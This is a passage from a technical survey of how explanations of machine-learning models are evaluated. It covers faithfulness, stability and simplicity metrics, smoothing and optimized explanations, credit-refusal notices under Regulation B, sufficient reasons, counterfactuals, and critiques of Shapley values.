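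Theorists have to explicitly rule out useless explanations that score perfectly. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) observes that giving each of P features an importance of 1/P is perfectly stable, so a proof that no attribution method can meet a set of conditions must include faithfulness as one of those conditions. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) adds a faithfulness condition to its impossibility results for the same reason.

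Stability and simplicity are therefore useful only as constraints on faithfulness or additions to it, and the faithfulness metric has to be hard to fool. Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, show what happens otherwise. They examined ADCC, a score for heat maps that combines three parts:

- Average Drop multiplies the image by the map and measures how much confidence the model loses.
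- Coherency checks whether the masked image produces a similar map.
- Complexity measures how much of the image the map highlights.

A map of all ones gets the best Average Drop because it leaves the image unchanged, but it has the worst possible complexity. A map with 0.5 almost everywhere does well on both measures. A network can often still recognize the image at half brightness, and the map's complexity is only about 0.5. If the model loses no confidence and the map stays the same, ADCC is 3/(1/1 + 1/0.5 + 1/1) = 0.75 out of 1. In tests on 1,000 photographs and four networks, this map scored about as well as real explanations. Domeniconi and colleagues replace Average Drop with a deletion test that compares removing the most important pixels first with removing the least important first, and the trivial maps then score low.

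### When smoothing helps

Stability and faithfulness don't always conflict. Yeh and colleagues prove that if an explanation changes much faster than the model does, its infidelity must be high for some nearby input. One remedy is smoothing, which replaces the explanation of an input with an average of the explanations of inputs around it. SmoothGrad does this with gradients.

One toy example is a function of two features, a and b, that rises like a staircase. At a = 20 and b = 11.9, its value is 16, and raising b to 15.9 increases the value to 18. But the gradient at the first point is (1, 0), which wrongly suggests that b doesn't matter. At b = 12.1 the gradient is (0, 1), so it is also unstable as an explanation. Averaging gradients over a wide area gives about (0.5, 0.5), which correctly predicts that raising b by 4 adds 2.

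Yeh and colleagues prove two general results. The max-sensitivity of a smoothed explanation is at most the average max-sensitivity of the original explanations around x. For infidelity, the bound is

INFD(smoothed, x) ≤ C₂ / (1 − 2√C₁) × (average infidelity of the original around x)

C₁ is small if the model's response to perturbations varies little across the neighbourhood compared with the error from using the neighbours' explanations at x. C₂ is at most 1, and it is small if the neighbours' errors have opposite signs and cancel. When the fraction is below 1, smoothing brings infidelity below the neighbourhood average, which Yeh and colleagues say is usually close to the infidelity at x.

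They state the theorem for C₁ up to 1/√2, or about 0.71, but it cannot hold above 1/4, where the denominator is negative and infidelity would have to be less than a negative number. The proof works only for C₁ below 1/4.

They also measured the effect of smoothing on images:

| Images and explainer | Max-sensitivity | After smoothing | Infidelity | After smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, gradient | 0.86 | 0.23 | 4.12 | 1.84 |
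| Handwritten digits, integrated gradients | 0.77 | 0.22 | 2.75 | 1.52 |
| Small colour photographs, gradient × input | 1.15 | 1.15 | 15.99 | 13.94 |
| Large photographs, integrated gradients | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Smoothing made neither metric worse anywhere in their main results. They report that it improved both metrics for every explainer and dataset, which is slightly too strong, because the third row shows no change in sensitivity. As they widened the smoothing neighbourhood on the handwritten digits, sensitivity kept falling, but infidelity first fell and then rose.

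Before measuring sensitivity, they rescaled every explanation to the same norm. Otherwise an explainer could cut its sensitivity to a hundredth by dividing every attribution by 100. Rescaling prevents this and excludes the all-zero list, but an explainer that returns any other fixed list for every input still scores perfectly.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) concludes from these results that the real tension is between fidelity at x and fidelity averaged over its neighbourhood. The staircase fits this description because its gradient is exactly right for tiny changes, while the smoothed version is better for large ones.

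### Property Optimized Explanations

Smoothing improves stability indirectly. Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations*, instead let the user decide how much each property matters and then search for the best explanation. Their method, Property Optimized Explanations (POE), minimizes a weighted sum of losses:

λ_F × (faithfulness loss) + λ_R × (robustness loss) + λ_C × (complexity)

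The faithfulness loss is the squared distance between each input's explanation and the model's gradient at that input. The average robustness loss is the sum, over all pairs of inputs, of the squared distance between their explanations multiplied by the similarity of the inputs. Users can also add a smoothness loss, which penalizes differences between the attributions of related features, such as neighbouring pixels.

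Tadesse and colleagues say that no explanation can be best on all four properties unless the model is linear. Even for a linear model, there is usually no such explanation. For example, the gradient of f = 2a + 3b is (2, 3) everywhere, so a perfectly faithful explanation has a complexity of 5, while the best possible complexity is 0.

A small invented case shows what the weights do. Two similar inputs, A and B, have one feature each, and the model's gradient is 1 at A and 3 at B. The faithfulness weight is 1, and the pair counts once:

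| Weight on robustness | Explanation of A | Explanation of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Extremely large | 2 | 2 |
| Robustness alone | any number | the same number |

Even a tiny weight on faithfulness is enough to select one of the infinitely many constant explanations, the average gradient.

Simplicity works similarly. If the faithfulness loss for the three-word review is the squared distance from the Shapley values, adding a complexity penalty with a weight of 0.25 subtracts 0.125 from each value, stopping at zero. This leaves 0.05 for "great", 0.045 for "superb" and nothing for "watchable". If the loss measures distance from the occlusion values instead, "watchable" is the last word to disappear as the weight grows. Preferring short explanations makes the disagreement between the two explainers more visible but doesn't settle it.

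The table also shows why robustness is harder to optimize than the other properties. The best explanation of A depends on the explanation of B, which depends on the explanations of inputs similar to B, and so on. A program can solve for all the explanations together if the user supplies all the inputs in advance. But when requests arrive one at a time, each explanation has to be consistent with explanations users haven't requested yet.

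For that case, Tadesse and colleagues use Gaussian process regression, a statistical method that estimates an unknown function from noisy measurements by assuming that its values at different inputs are correlated. Here the unknown function is the ideal explanation, and the noisy measurements are the model's gradients at sampled inputs. They prove that the most probable function approaches the minimizer of the weighted sum as the number of sampled inputs grows. The proof requires the similarity weights to match the correlations assumed in the Gaussian process. It also requires all values of the average explanation to be treated as equally likely before any measurements, just as all constant explanations are equally robust. This version covers faithfulness, average robustness and smoothness, but not complexity.

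SmoothGrad and LIME have no such weights. Their nearest equivalent is δ, which sets the size of the neighbourhood they sample, and a larger δ is supposed to make explanations more stable. Tadesse and colleagues tested this on simple functions of three variables. On a sum of cubes, increasing SmoothGrad's δ made the explanations less faithful and no more robust. On a sum of exponentials, changing δ in SmoothGrad or LIME could make the explanations both less faithful and less robust.

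The SmoothGrad results follow from how averaging changes the gradient. The gradient of x³ is 3x², and averaging it over random noise with standard deviation δ gives 3x² + 3δ². Every explanation shifts by the same amount, so the differences between them stay the same. For eˣ, averaging multiplies the gradient by e^(δ²/2), which is about 1.65 when δ is 1, so the differences grow. This increase is compatible with the max-sensitivity bound that Yeh and colleagues proved, because the average sensitivity around a point on an exponential curve is higher than the sensitivity at the point.

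POE was the only method that reliably covered the full range of trade-offs. It was likely to do best, since it optimizes the losses used in the comparison. The experiments also gave every pair of inputs the same similarity, however far apart they were, whereas SmoothGrad averages only over nearby points. The comparison is better evidence that δ is an unreliable control than that POE's explanations are more useful. POE can also be slow on large inputs such as images when it has to solve the whole optimization problem directly.

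### Which property helps with which task

Someone still has to choose the weights, and the right choice probably depends on what the explanation is for. Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024) tested this with people in *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*. They treated sparsity and robustness as constraints and made each explanation as faithful as they could within them. Taken literally, their formula for sparsity requires every attribution to be zero, and they reject such an explanation as uninformative. In practice, they allowed two non-zero attributions. Their robust explanations were the same for every input.

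They first ran the tasks on simulated users, which were small decision trees, and predicted 17 differences between pairs of explanation types. They then recruited 287 people, of whom 156 passed comprehension checks. Participants treated imaginary aliens, with explanations that came from an "alien researcher". Each participant did one task with one type of explanation, studying 10 solved examples before answering 30 questions. The four types were faithful, sparse, robust, and both sparse and robust:

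| Task | Predicted best | All participants | Better-scoring half of each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether the model used a forbidden feature | Faithful | Faithful beat the other three | Faithful beat the other three |
| Say whether the score rises or falls after a change | Robust | Robust beat sparse only | Robust beat the other three |
| Predict the model's output | Faithful and sparse tie | Faithful beat sparse-and-robust | Faithful beat robust and sparse-and-robust |
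| Predict the output under time pressure | Sparse | No significant difference | Sparse beat faithful |

Seven of the 17 predicted differences appeared among all participants and 13 among the better-scoring halves, and none was reversed. The result for the better-scoring halves deserves less weight because the groups had a median of 10 people, so half a group is about five. Selecting people by their scores also reduces the variation within each group, which makes differences easier to detect. Nofshin and colleagues chose models that would force the properties to conflict, so the study shows that the choice of property can matter but not how often this happens.

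The first task shows a drawback of simplicity. The model often relied on the forbidden feature only slightly, so an explanation limited to two features could show its influence as zero. One participant noticed this and doubted the alien researcher.

The success of robust explanations on the second task is more surprising, since they never changed. For each feature, the model's score followed a straight trend with a small, rapid wave on top. The faithful explanations gave the local slope of the wave, while the robust ones gave the slope of the trend. In one question, a measurement falls by 15. If the trend's slope is 20, the trend lowers the score by 300 and the wave can change it by at most 10, so the trend determines the answer. For tiny changes, the robust explanations had about seven times the error of the faithful ones (23.69 against 3.26), but the task involved large changes. Stability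 alone could not have helped, because a constant explanation with the wrong slopes would have been just as stable.

Some participants may not have used the robust explanations at all. In their written strategies, they described rules they had worked out from the solved examples, such as which measurements raise the risk score. Nofshin and colleagues suggest that explanations that never changed were easier to ignore, which left people free to study the measurements.

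## Reasons for refusing credit: one legal requirement, several possible tests

Researchers in the cases so far chose what an explanation should do, but when a US lender refuses credit, the law partly decides this. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles the applicant to a statement of reasons, which must contain the specific reasons for the refusal, according to the text on GovInfo. Regulation B implements the act, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, publishes the rule with an official interpretation. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender generally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant. The lender must give the principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them, and saying only that the applicant didn't reach the lender's qualifying score is not enough.

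The interpretation, in the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, adds several conditions:

- The reasons must accurately describe the factors that the lender actually considered or scored.
- If a scoring system led to the refusal, the notice may name only factors in that system, and it may not omit any that was a principal reason.
- The notice need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is acceptable.
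- No fixed number of reasons applies, but more than four are unlikely to help.

A notice is therefore a rationale, a short list of factors without numbers, and the law requires it to be faithful.

The interpretation also gives two methods for choosing the reasons. Both pick the factors on which the applicant's score falls furthest below an average, either the average for applicants who barely passed or the average for all applicants. Any other method is acceptable if its results are substantially similar to those of either one. This test resembles the metric that Zhou and Shah build from an explainer, which scores an explanation by its distance from the explainer's output, but nobody has defined the distance for "substantially similar" results. Both methods assume that each factor has its own score, which is true of a traditional scorecard, where points for each factor are added up, but not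 of a neural network.

The CFPB changed other parts of Regulation B in 2026. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, a final rule of April 22, with an effective date of July 21, removed the "effects test", which concerned policies with discriminatory effects, intended or not. The rule also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted special-purpose credit programs. The Government Accountability Office's review, *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), lists the same three subjects, not notices of refusal. The changes are still in dispute. Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026) describes a lawsuit of October 29. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* reports that it is the second against the rule.

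### Three choices inside a metric

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega use these notices as a case study in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. The law requires accuracy, but metrics for accuracy can disagree. The paper defines two metrics as rank-non-equivalent if, for at least one model and input, they rank two explanations in opposite orders. Metrics that rarely disagree can therefore still be rank-non-equivalent.

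Their example is a model with four features and a score of 20 when all four are present:

| Attributions for features 1 to 4 | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

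Each explanation scores better on one metric. Infidelity here uses only single deletions, so the occlusion values in the top row score perfectly on it. Removing feature 3 alone lowers the model's score by only 2 points, and removing feature 4 alone lowers it by 1, but removing both lowers it by 19, so the bottom row scores better on comprehensiveness. The model is not especially odd, since adding a feature never lowers its score.

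To find where metrics part ways, Shanklin and colleagues break each one into three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, which response from the model counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. They rewrite eight published metrics in this form, keeping each metric's ranking of explanations intact, and sort them into three families. Here is one from each:

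| Family | Example | Altered inputs | Response that counts | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attributions should track changes in the score | Faithfulness correlation | Replace a random set of features with baseline values | The score drop, paired with the set's summed attributions | Correlation across the pairs |
| Changing the important features should change the score | Comprehensiveness | Delete the rationale | A large drop in the score | None needed for a single deletion |
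| The important features should be enough, or the others should not matter | Prediction gap on unimportant features | Add noise to the features outside the top few | A small change in either direction | Average |

Some tests do not fit this division well. In the correlation, no single pair counts for or against the explanation, so the second choice means little until the third is made. ROAR does not fit at all, because it trains a new model instead of testing the original one.

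### How a bank's researchers pick the reasons

The procedure in the case study comes from researchers at the bank Wells Fargo. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, assume a model that estimates the probability of default and a lender that refuses anyone above a threshold. The procedure works as follows:

1. Choose a reference profile that the lender would approve.
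2. Combine closely related measurements into factors, such as several measures of late payment.
3. Compute each factor's Shapley value for the log-odds of default, ln(p/(1 − p)), by switching the factors from the reference values to the applicant's in every order and averaging the effects.
4. Name the factors with the largest values.

If the model adds up a separate effect for each factor, the order makes no difference and the calculation takes one subtraction per factor. The averaging matters only when factors interact.

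Nair and colleagues tried the procedure on a neural network trained with simulated data on credit-card customers. They set the threshold at 25 percent and used a favourable reference profile, at the 75th percentile of each measurement, with a default probability of 1.6 percent. These are each factor's shares of the gap between the reference and two refused applicants:

| Factor | Applicant A (29.4% risk) | Applicant B (85.8% risk) |
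|---|---|---|
| Age of credit history | 59.4% | 30.2% |
| Recent credit inquiries | 36.2% | 0% |
| Balances | 3.9% | −5.5% |
| Use of credit limits | 0.5% | −0.3% |
| Late payments | 0% | 75.7% |

A two-reason notice would tell A about credit history and inquiries, and B about late payments and credit history.

The grouping affects that result. Without it, B's largest contributions are the number of accounts at least 30 days late (31.3 percent), the amount past due (28.9 percent) and the age of the credit history (26.5 percent). A two-reason notice would then cite late payment twice and omit credit history. Grouping the other measurements also raises credit history's contribution from 1.565 to 1.785, although nothing was merged with it.

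The Shapley values always add up to the full gap, which can make the answer look more certain than it is. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) points out that an exact total does not show that the lender chose the right reference. The total also does not identify which measurement within a group the notice should name. A large contribution from revolving credit could come from a high balance or a low limit, and the applicant would need to know which.

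### A metric built to fit the procedure

Shanklin and colleagues work backwards from the procedure to a metric that it solves. Let N be a notice that names k factors, and let s be the log-odds of default. The test repeatedly picks a random group of factors D, resets them to the reference values, and computes

Corr( s(x) − s(x with D reset), |N ∩ D| / k )

The second quantity is the share of the notice's factors that the test has reset. A notice scores well if the applicant's risk falls most when the test resets many of the notice's factors. The test picks groups of factors using the same weights that make the Shapley value minimize infidelity, but it never picks the empty group or the full one. Leaving out the full group does not change the order of the factors here, because that group adds the same amount to every factor.

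For notices of a fixed length, they prove that this correlation equals the average Shapley value of the named factors times a positive constant, plus another constant. (If every reset changes the risk equally, the correlation is undefined and all notices tie.) The best notices are therefore exactly those that the bank's procedure selects.

To check this on the three-word review, suppose a notice names one word and the reference is the empty review, so that the six deletions of one or two words are equally likely. The correlation is 0.40 for "great", 0.37 for "superb" and −0.03 for "watchable". These are in the same order as the words' Shapley values of 0.175, 0.170 and 0.105, and the gaps between them have the same proportions.

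A perfect score is no evidence for the procedure. But the formula is more useful than a distance from the explainer's output, because it describes how the model must behave for a notice to score well. People can now defend or dispute each choice in the formula.

### What the legal setting settles

Shanklin and colleagues examine two of these choices, the reference profile and the treatment of interactions, and leave the others for later work.

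They argue that the reference should be close to the approval threshold. A notice explains why the lender refused an application instead of approving it, and one purpose of notices is to show applicants where they fell short. The regulation's comparison with applicants who just passed also supports a reference near the threshold.

Applicant A's log-odds are −0.876, compared with −1.099 at the threshold and −4.117 at the reference. The procedure divides up the full gap of 3.241 between A and the reference, but A missed approval by only 0.223, about 7 percent of that gap. The rest is the difference between a barely acceptable customer and a very good one. Nair and colleagues allow other references, including the closest point on the approval boundary, but they warn that the boundary is itself an estimate and that a different reference for each applicant may be hard to explain to customers.

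The argument for a reference near the threshold seems right, but the law does not require one. The interpretation's other method compares the applicant with the average of all applicants, including those the lender refused.

Interactions are harder. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high use of credit limits together add 4 to the log-odds, but neither adds anything alone:

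| Factor | Shapley value | Fall in log-odds if only this factor improves |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High use of credit limits | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The bank's procedure would select late payments and inquiries as the reasons. Occlusion (right-hand column) would select the other two factors. If the credit bureau had misreported the applicant's use of credit limits, the bank's notice would give the applicant no reason to check that figure, even though correcting it would help more than fixing either listed factor.

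That counts against the Shapley ranking, but occlusion has the opposite weakness. If the penalty applies when either factor is bad, and both are, improving one alone changes nothing. Occlusion therefore gives zero to both, much as it gives almost nothing to "great" and "superb". The Shapley value avoids this, and it never counts a joint effect twice. The official interpretation has no rule for dividing joint effects, and since a lender need not state the size of any contribution in a notice, it doesn't require a division. Shanklin and colleagues leave the question open. A lender can sometimes avoid it by naming more reasons (four would cover every factor in this example), but must still make a choice when a model has dozens of factors.

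### Why the metrics disagree

Disagreement between metrics could have three sources, which may occur together:

- **Rival concepts.** People may mean different things by faithfulness, as they do by fairness. Some might require an explanation to match the model's internal computation, while others care only about what happens when features disappear.
- **Different specifications.** People may share a concept that is too incomplete to test until someone decides what the explanation states about the model and which comparisons bear on it.
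- **Measurement error.** The metrics may be imperfect instruments for one fixed quantity.

Shanklin and colleagues favour the view that the eight metrics have different specifications, meaning that they differ in what they measure, not in how well they measure it. Their reasons are that each rewritten metric keeps its original ranking, and that all eight judge an explanation by the model's scores on the original and altered inputs, which they take as a shared standard of accuracy. They also argue, independently of the eight metrics, that only a definite statement can be accurate and that a list of factors is not yet definite. A notice that names "credit history" could mean that the refusal depended on credit history, or that credit history was enough to cause it.

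The last argument is the strongest of these. The metrics share a standard partly because of how they were selected. The framework admits only metrics that use the model's scores, and none of the eight measures whether an explanation matches the internal computation. Shanklin and colleagues limit their conclusion to metrics of this type. Keeping the original rankings doesn't rule out measurement error either. A vocabulary test and a number puzzle measure different things, yet psychologists can treat both as imperfect measures of intelligence. Scores from two such measures should at least tend to rise and fall together, which researchers can check.

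Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, ran such checks with methods from psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement. They used one image classifier, 10,000 small photographs, four explainers and an edge detector that ignores the model. One metric correlates each pixel's attribution with the effect of changing that pixel alone. Two others change pixels in order, starting with either the most or the least important. The table gives the range of correlations between metrics across the four explainers:

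| Metrics compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Single-pixel metric and most important first | 0.00 to 0.34 |
| Most important first and least important first | 0.16 to 0.77 |
| Most important first, with average colour and with random colours as replacements | 0.58 to 0.77 |

The result in the middle row is worse than it looks, because a high score is good when the most important pixels are changed first and bad when the least important are changed first. If the correlations use raw scores, as they appear to, heat maps that do well on one test tend to do badly on the other. This is probably because the model loses confidence on some images whichever pixels are changed.

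The order of the explainers also reversed. When removed pixels were replaced with the average colour, gradient × input ranked first if the most important pixels were removed first, but last if the least important pixels were removed first. The results are averages over 10,000 images, which leaves too little random error to explain the reversal. The tests' different specifications can explain it, since one test checks that the top pixels matter and the other checks that the bottom pixels don't.

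Some of the disagreement still looks like measurement error. When pixels were replaced with random colours instead of the average colour, SHAP ranked first instead of gradient × input, although the statement being tested was the same. The edge detector was among the best methods when the least important pixels were replaced first, partly because it gives low importance to flat areas of colour, where replacing pixels with the average colour removes little information. Shanklin and colleagues accept that the choice of replacement can belong to the specification or to the measurement, depending on the setting. The correlations cannot show whether the disagreement comes from different specifications or rival concepts, because either would produce low agreement.

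Tomsett and colleagues also found that each metric ranked the explainers inconsistently from image to image. Their measure of consistency, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for random ones, never exceeded 0.48. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) uses the same check because a stable ranking makes it easier to choose an explainer for future images. But an explainer may be more faithful on one image than on another, so a changing ranking doesn't necessarily mean the metric is wrong.

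Tomsett and colleagues caution that results from one model and one task can show only that such metrics may be unreliable, and they advise developers to use several metrics. Averaging the results makes sense if the metrics are noisy measurements of one quantity. But if they test different statements, a lender has to decide which statement it is making in its notice and use the metric that tests it.

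## Sufficient reasons and counterfactuals: definitions that can be checked exactly

A refusal notice that lists factors can mean that those factors were enough for the refusal, or that the refusal depended on them. Researchers have defined both ideas exactly. A sufficient reason is a set of feature values that guarantees the model's decision, and a counterfactual is a similar input that gets a different decision. Each definition states the condition an explanation must meet, so an explanation can in principle be checked exactly.

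### Sufficient reasons

Let c(x) be the class that a model predicts for an input x. A set S of features is sufficient for that prediction if every input that agrees with x on S gets the same class:

for every input z: if zᵢ = xᵢ for all i in S, then c(z) = c(x)

The set of all features always passes, so the definition adds a second condition, minimality: removing any feature from S breaks the guarantee. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, call such a set an abductive explanation. Others call it a prime-implicant explanation, after a term from logic. (The sufficiency metric has a similar name, but it gives a graded score and looks only at what happens when the other words are missing.)

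Marques-Silva and Huang (2024), in *Explainability is Not a Game*, imagine a college that uses a decision tree to predict how many extracurricular activities a student will take up:

| Student | Predicted activities |
|---|---|
| Honors student | 1 |
| Other student, arts, urban household | 7 |
| Other student, arts, non-urban household | 4 |
| Other student, humanities or sciences | 0 |

The tree predicts one activity for an honors student from an urban household who studies sciences. "Honors student" is a sufficient reason for this prediction, because the tree predicts one activity for honors students in all six combinations of household and field. It is minimal, because without it the prediction could be zero. There is no other minimal sufficient reason.

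Some inputs have several minimal reasons. Suppose a program labels a three-word review "strongly positive" if the model score is at least 0.81, and the other possible inputs are the same review with words deleted. "Great" is sufficient alone, because every version that contains it scores at least 0.82. "Superb" and "watchable" are sufficient together, because the versions that contain both score 0.93 or 0.95. Neither is sufficient without the other, because alone they score 0.80 and 0.60. The review therefore has one minimal reason of one word and another of two words. These reasons depend on the threshold, and "watchable" is in none of them at 0.80 but in all of them at 0.90.

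### Dropping features one by one

The usual algorithm needs a solver, a program that can prove statements about all possible inputs:

1. Fix every feature at its actual value.
2. Release one feature and ask the solver whether the prediction can now change.
3. If it can't, leave the feature free. If it can, fix the feature again.
4. Repeat for each of the other features.

One pass over the features is enough because fixing more features never makes a sufficient set insufficient. A feature that was needed while many others were fixed is therefore still needed after some of them are released.

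The result depends on the order in which the program releases words. If it releases "great" first, it then has to keep both "superb" and "watchable". If it releases those two first, it ends with "great" alone. Both results meet the definition of minimal, but only the second is the smallest possible.

Finding the smallest reason is much harder than finding a minimal one. For a neural network, even checking a single set is NP-hard, so the known methods can take exponential time in the worst case. Ignatiev and colleagues note that finding a minimal reason takes a number of solver calls proportional to the number of features. Finding the smallest reason is hard for Σ₂ᵖ, a class that computer scientists believe lies above NP, because the program has to search through sets and rule out every exception for each one. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Feature Interactions Break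 Explainability?* that this search can require exponentially many solver calls, each solving an NP-hard problem.

Simpler networks can avoid the problem. A neural additive model computes a separate score from each feature and adds up the scores, and for these models a program can find a smallest reason with a linear number of solver calls. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) illustrates the difference between a smallest reason and one that is merely minimal. Refaeli and colleagues prove that the task becomes hard again if each part of the model can depend on several features, even when that number is small and fixed.

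One of their remedies is to change the definition. In their example, two parts of a model share a feature that the explanation leaves free. If the feature is 0, the parts contribute −2 and 3. If it is 1, they contribute 3 and −2. The total is 1 either way, so the prediction stays positive. Under what they call strong sufficiency, each part may use its own value for the missing feature. If the first part uses 0 and the second uses 1, the total is −4, so the explanation fails. Strong sufficiency is easier to optimize because the solver can treat each part separately. Every explanation that passes is also sufficient in the ordinary sense, but it may contain more features than necessary.

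### How large a network solvers can handle

De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, report that earlier programs could find provably minimal reasons for networks with 20 to 60 ReLUs, units that turn negative numbers into zero. Their own experiments used networks with up to 230,000 ReLUs and 17 million parameters. These networks are still far smaller than language models with billions of parameters, and the larger ones had been specially trained to make verification succeed.

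Their guarantees also cover only inputs close to the original. On handwritten digits, each free pixel could change by at most 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. A set of pixels that passes this test might fail if the free pixels could take any value.

The solver had 60 seconds for each question. If it runs out of time, the standard algorithm keeps the pixel fixed, which is safe but can leave unnecessary pixels in the explanation. For the largest network, the algorithm took about four hours per digit and kept 452 of the 784 pixels. The solver never found an input that changed the prediction, so it did not show that any of those pixels was needed.

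De Palma and colleagues instead mark such a pixel as unknown and let it vary while the solver tests the others. This took 74 minutes per digit and produced explanations of about 457 pixels. The solver found a changed prediction for 207 of these pixels and left 249 undecided. These figures are averages over only three images.

The 207 pixels may not be needed, because changing the prediction may also require the undecided pixels to vary. In an example with nine features, feature 8 can vary safely under the standard algorithm but counts as decisive under the new one. De Palma and colleagues call their explanations "verifier-optimal", and their definition explicitly refers to the solver. This is an honest way to report a timeout, but it loses some of the appeal of a purely logical definition, because a better solver could change the explanation of the same prediction by the same network.

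### Reasons that usually hold

Guaranteed reasons can be too long for anyone to read. A common relaxation requires the prediction to hold with a probability of at least δ when the other features vary at random:

P(c(z) = c(x) | z agrees with x on S) ≥ δ

*Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* (2021) describes the relaxed explanations as easier to interpret, though they hold for most inputs instead of all. Someone also has to choose δ and decide how likely each input is. If all versions of the three-word review are equally likely and δ is 0.75, each of the three words passes on its own. "Superb" and "watchable" each get the label "strongly positive" in three of the four versions that contain them. The relaxed definition no longer distinguishes them from "great", which guarantees the label.

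The relaxation also removes the property that made one pass enough, because a larger set of fixed features can fail where a smaller set within it succeeds. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) use a model with three yes-or-no features. It returns the second feature if the first is 1, and the third feature otherwise. For the input (1, 1, 1), the prediction is 1. If only the third feature is fixed, the prediction stays at 1 for three quarters of the possible inputs. If the first feature is fixed too, the share falls to one half, because the output then equals the second feature.

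Checking a set now involves counting inputs instead of looking for a single exception. According to *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022), finding a smallest probabilistic reason is hard for NP^PP, a class that contains Σ₂ᵖ, so the weaker guarantee doesn't make the exact computation easier. Sampling takes less computation, but *Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* notes that an approximate answer may lose the formal guarantee.

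### Counterfactuals and their metrics

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed telling people what would have changed a decision. A bank might tell an applicant that an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000 would have led to a loan. To find such a statement, a program looks for a new input x′ that minimizes

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

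Here y′ is the desired output and d is a distance. The program increases λ until the model's output is close enough to y′. Wachter and colleagues favour a distance that divides the change in each feature by how much that feature typically varies in the data, then adds up the results.

The usual metrics for counterfactuals come almost directly from this formula:

| Part of the formula | Metric | What it measures |
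|---|---|---|
| (f(x′) − y′)² | Validity | Whether the new input gets the desired output |
| d(x, x′) | Proximity | How close it is to the original |
| The choice of d | Sparsity | How few features change |

Sparsity has no term of its own, but the choice of distance affects it. Suppose an applicant is 10 points short, and one unit of feature A is worth 2 points while one unit of feature B is worth 1. If distance is the sum of the changes, the closest solution raises only A, by 5. If it is straight-line distance, the closest solution raises A by 4 and B by 2, since √(4² + 2²) is about 4.47. When a tester measures proximity with one distance, a method that minimizes the other can score worse than a method that minimizes the tester's, even if both searches are perfect.

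A counterfactual's validity is easy to check, because it takes one run of the model. Proving that no closer input would also change the output is harder, because the claim covers every closer input. A solver has to rule out counterexamples, as it does for a sufficient reason.

A counterfactual must change part of every sufficient reason, because any reason left intact would guarantee the old prediction. In the three-word review, with the threshold at 0.81, the minimal sufficient reasons are "great" alone and the pair "superb" and "watchable". Removing the label "strongly positive" therefore requires deleting "great" and at least one of the other two words. Deleting "great" and "superb" leaves a score of 0.60, and deleting "great" and "watchable" leaves 0.80.

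Researchers later added plausibility and actionability as requirements because the nearest input that produces the desired output may be useless as advice. For an image, that input can be the original plus noise too faint for a viewer to notice. Security researchers call this an adversarial example, and the original formula doesn't exclude it. A counterfactual is plausible if it resembles real data and actionable if the person could make the change, which rules out becoming younger or erasing a past default.

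Neither actionability nor plausibility is a suitable requirement for every purpose. Wachter and colleagues discuss three uses of counterfactuals: understanding a decision, contesting it and altering future decisions. Actionability matters mainly for the last. If changing an applicant's recorded ethnicity would reverse a refusal, the applicant can't change their ethnicity but has an excellent reason to contest the decision. A strict plausibility requirement could also hide that a model reacts to noise.

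### Testing Shapley values against sufficient reasons

A definition with a yes-or-no answer can also test other explainers. *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (2019) used logical reasons to check explanations that came without guarantees. Huang and Marques-Silva used such reasons to judge Shapley values. They call a feature relevant if it appears in at least one minimal sufficient reason, and irrelevant otherwise. An irrelevant feature is never needed to keep the prediction or to change it, as *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) emphasizes.

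The Shapley values in this dispute average the model's output over all possible values of the unknown features, instead of deleting words. For the honors student, they turn out as follows. The second tree differs from the first only in its predictions for arts students outside the honors program, which are 3 and 2 instead of 7 and 4:

| Feature | Relevant? | Shapley value, first tree | Shapley value, second tree |
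|---|---|---|---|
| Honors student | Yes | 0 | 0.28 |
| Urban household | No | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Field of study | No | −0.50 | −0.22 |

In the first tree, the only relevant feature gets a value of zero because its effects cancel, while an irrelevant feature gets the largest value. Learning only that the student is in the honors program lowers the average prediction from 1.42 to 1. But if we already know that the student studies sciences, learning the same fact raises the average from 0.5 to 1.

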